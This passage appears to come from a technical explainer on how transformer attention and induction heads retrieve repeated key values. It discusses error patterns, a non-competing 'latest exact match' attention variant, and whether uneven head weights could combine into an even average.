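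When a model got the latest value wrong, 56% of its errors were other values of the same key. These values tended to come from early in the text when there were few updates, and from closer to the middle on average when there were many. Choosing evenly among the earlier values would also put the average near the middle.

Chattaraj and Raj suggest that attention picks a single winner when many values compete. They found that, with 200 or more values per key, a model's accuracy on the latest values in a given run tended to be either above 85% or below 5%. But each run tested the model on 46 keys. If attention picked a winner separately for each key, the model should usually get some keys right and others wrong. Getting nearly all of them right or nearly all wrong suggests a shared cause, such as how the model approached the task in that run.

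Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, proposes a kind of attention in which matches do not compete. Each head reads only the most recent earlier position whose key exactly matches the query, so a new value stored under the same key replaces the old one. At the larger sizes Brösamle trained, language models of this kind had about the same prediction loss as softmax transformers that had slightly more than half as many parameters.

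### Could uneven heads add up to an even average?

A model has many induction heads, and their outputs add up in the residual stream, so heads that each weight matches unevenly could still produce a nearly equal average together. Suppose one head gives the three matches in A B A B A C A weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If both heads affect the output equally, the combined weights are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. B then gets 65% and C gets 35%, close to the 67% and 33% they would get if all matches had equal weight.

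This works only if the biases point in different directions. If every head gives more weight to recent tokens, adding heads doesn't remove that bias. Heads can also differ in how strongly they affect the output, so one strong head could outweigh several weak ones.

No one seems to have tested this idea directly. The results of Bajaj and colleagues count somewhat against it, because the models' predictions were still uneven after all the heads had contributed. But other parts of a network can also favor certain positions, so the combined output of the induction heads might have been more even than the predictions. Oskin added up the attention of all 1,024 heads, but used the sum to pick one occurrence and didn't measure how evenly the attention was spread.

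A direct test would use texts in which several equally long matches are followed by different tokens. Researchers could add up the induction heads' weights on each match, counting each head in proportion to its effect on the logits. They could then equalize the weights across matches within each head, keeping that head's total weight on the matches fixed, and measure how much the model's predictions change. If the predictions barely changed, an equal average would describe the heads well as a group, even though it doesn't describe any single head.
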